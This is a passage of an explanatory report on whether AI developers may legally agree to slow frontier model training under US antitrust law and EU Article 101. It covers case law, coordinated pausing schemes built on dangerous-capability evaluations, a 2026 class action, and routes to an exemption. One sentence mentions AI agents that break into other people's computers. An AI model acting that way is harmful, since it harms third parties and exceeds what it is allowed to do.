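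The developers would also have to deal with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

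The developers make a very similar argument when they say that racing makes them careless. They could try to argue that a limit would benefit customers, who want agents that don't break into other people's computers, but if customers will pay for reliability, each company already has a reason to provide it without an agreement. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, made this point in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). The best argument for a joint limit is that it would reduce harm to people who aren't customers, but that is the benefit American courts are least able to count.

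A limit on pretraining alone would leave developers free to compete on price, service and elicitation. That would help them if a court applied the rule of reason, but it might not persuade the court to apply that rule instead of condemning the agreement outright. Courts condemn price-fixing even though the companies involved usually still compete on quality.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU. It specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and it can act against American companies whose agreements affect the European market.

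In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. Although AI developers would be holding back a source of danger rather than a safeguard, they too would be limiting technical development.

Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exemption. An agreement qualifies if it meets all four of these conditions:

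- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove that they meet these conditions. They could argue that safer AI is technical progress that benefits everyone, including their customers, so Europe may be more open to a safety argument than the United States. Indispensability would be harder to show, because a critic could point to alternatives such as better monitoring or a delay before release. A halt by all the leading developers might also fail the last condition, though less clearly if they kept competing with their existing models.

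### Forms of coordination

Developers can coordinate in ways that carry much less risk than a joint halt. The ratings below are for US law.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide separately to slow down, and say so publicly | Low | Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Jointly ask the government for limits | Low | Supreme Court decisions since 1961 protect joint petitions, even self-interested ones |
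| Develop shared safety tests and standards | Low to moderate | Standards can improve products, but one that determines when training may continue starts to restrict output |
| Exchange sensitive figures in private | Moderate to high | Each company learns how hard it needs to compete |
| Agree to halt large training runs | High | A court may treat it as a bare restriction of output |

Pretraining loss could fall under several of these headings. When OpenAI publishes a finished model's loss, customers and researchers learn from it as well as competitors. If OpenAI privately told Anthropic its next model's target loss and when the run would start, Anthropic would learn mainly whether it needed to hurry. An evaluator who works with both companies could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each had kept to a limit.

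A conditional promise to delay training is legally riskier than an independent decision to delay. If Anthropic offers to delay its next training run provided that OpenAI and Google DeepMind delay theirs, and they accept, the three have an agreement. Even if they refuse, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can pursue the offer as an invitation to collude, though it has mostly used this power against proposals to raise prices.

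### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead examines under US law. Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers are told and pause work on similar models. They publish no related research while they investigate and add safeguards, and they resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

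The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk because there is no agreement. In the second, developers sign a contract with each other, and there is a considerable risk that a court would condemn it as illegal per se.

In the third version each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This may not help much, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for the rule of reason. In the fourth version the law requires the pause, and companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

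Coordinated pausing starts with evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A limit on pretraining loss would stop models that nobody has tested, some of which might be harmless. The limit would therefore probably be harder to defend as a narrow response to a known problem, even though it is a better way to encourage elicitation.

### The suit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

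The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. They also cite the July statement by employees, which referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

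The plaintiffs' claim looks fairly weak on this evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough to support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. Four executives said publicly that they liked an idea, but they didn't set a speed, a limit or a starting date, and their companies went on releasing stronger models. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if the companies agreed on limits, as Altman and Brockman proposed in November.

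*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 27 October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and rely on arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in mid-November that the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

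Losing such a case could be expensive, because successful plaintiffs in private antitrust suits receive three times their loss. If a slowdown made subscriptions worth $1 less a month to 20 million people for a year, they would lose $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei recognized the problem in his essay. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it need not take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

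Both can be right if they had different activities in mind. Companies can already test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and bring in evaluators. A joint limit on the speed of development is much more likely to need legal protection. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

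Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading developers wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller companies.

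The worry is reasonable for rules that are expensive to follow, since large companies can afford them more easily. It applies less to a limit on how low pretraining loss can go, which would stop the leaders first and let smaller rivals catch up.

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, and wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. Acting on that advice would be legally risky. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that officials had known about their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that official tolerance gave them no immunity. The White House accord offers no immunity either, since none of the terms reported in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* suspends antitrust law.

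In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the development of new capabilities for safety reasons needed special protection. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead. A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the ruling in the engineers' case arguably forbids it and other social goals might then be weighed too.

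Several of these experts expected the rule of reason to protect genuine safety cooperation. That is plausible for shared tests, but the rule would protect a joint halt only if a court applied it and the companies could then win without relying on safety as a justification.

### Routes to a lawful agreement

| Route | Who must act | Protection from the government | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
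| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Fairly good until the agencies change them | None |
| Advance review | The companies ask and the Justice Department answers | A statement of its present intentions | None |
| Defense Production Act | The president approves the agreement | A legal defence | A legal defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Full, within its terms | Full, within its terms |
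| Limit imposed by law | Congress, or a regulator with the necessary power | Full for companies that comply | Full for companies that comply |

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The old guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm. Joint research qualified if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. An agreement among all the leading developers could hardly meet that condition, so new guidelines would need a separate provision for AI safety. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a useful model for sharing technical warnings, but Mondaq points out that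 it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

For an advance review, the companies would have to describe their plan to the Justice Department, specifying the training runs covered, the limit and the end date. The department could say that it didn't intend to sue, say that it would, or decline to answer. Felstead suggests that fear of an unclear answer, or of prompting an investigation, may explain why developers haven't used this procedure.

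Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it here, the administration would have to decide that slowing AI served national defence. That seems unlikely under Trump, who rejected Amodei's September plan.

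Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the agencies. In the subscription example, the companies would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific risks and are transparent, temporary and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That wording would help companies share warnings but doesn't obviously cover an agreement to stop training.

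A limit imposed by law, as Amodei proposed in his second essay, would be the safest option for companies. Congress would have to pass the law and give an agency the staff and access to enforce it. An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, so companies relying on one would still need to satisfy Article 101.

Anthropic's next pretraining run is due to begin in January 2027, and Congress is very unlikely to act by then. A joint six-week delay would suit an advance review well because it is short and precisely defined. In 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, so officials could reply before January if they wanted to.
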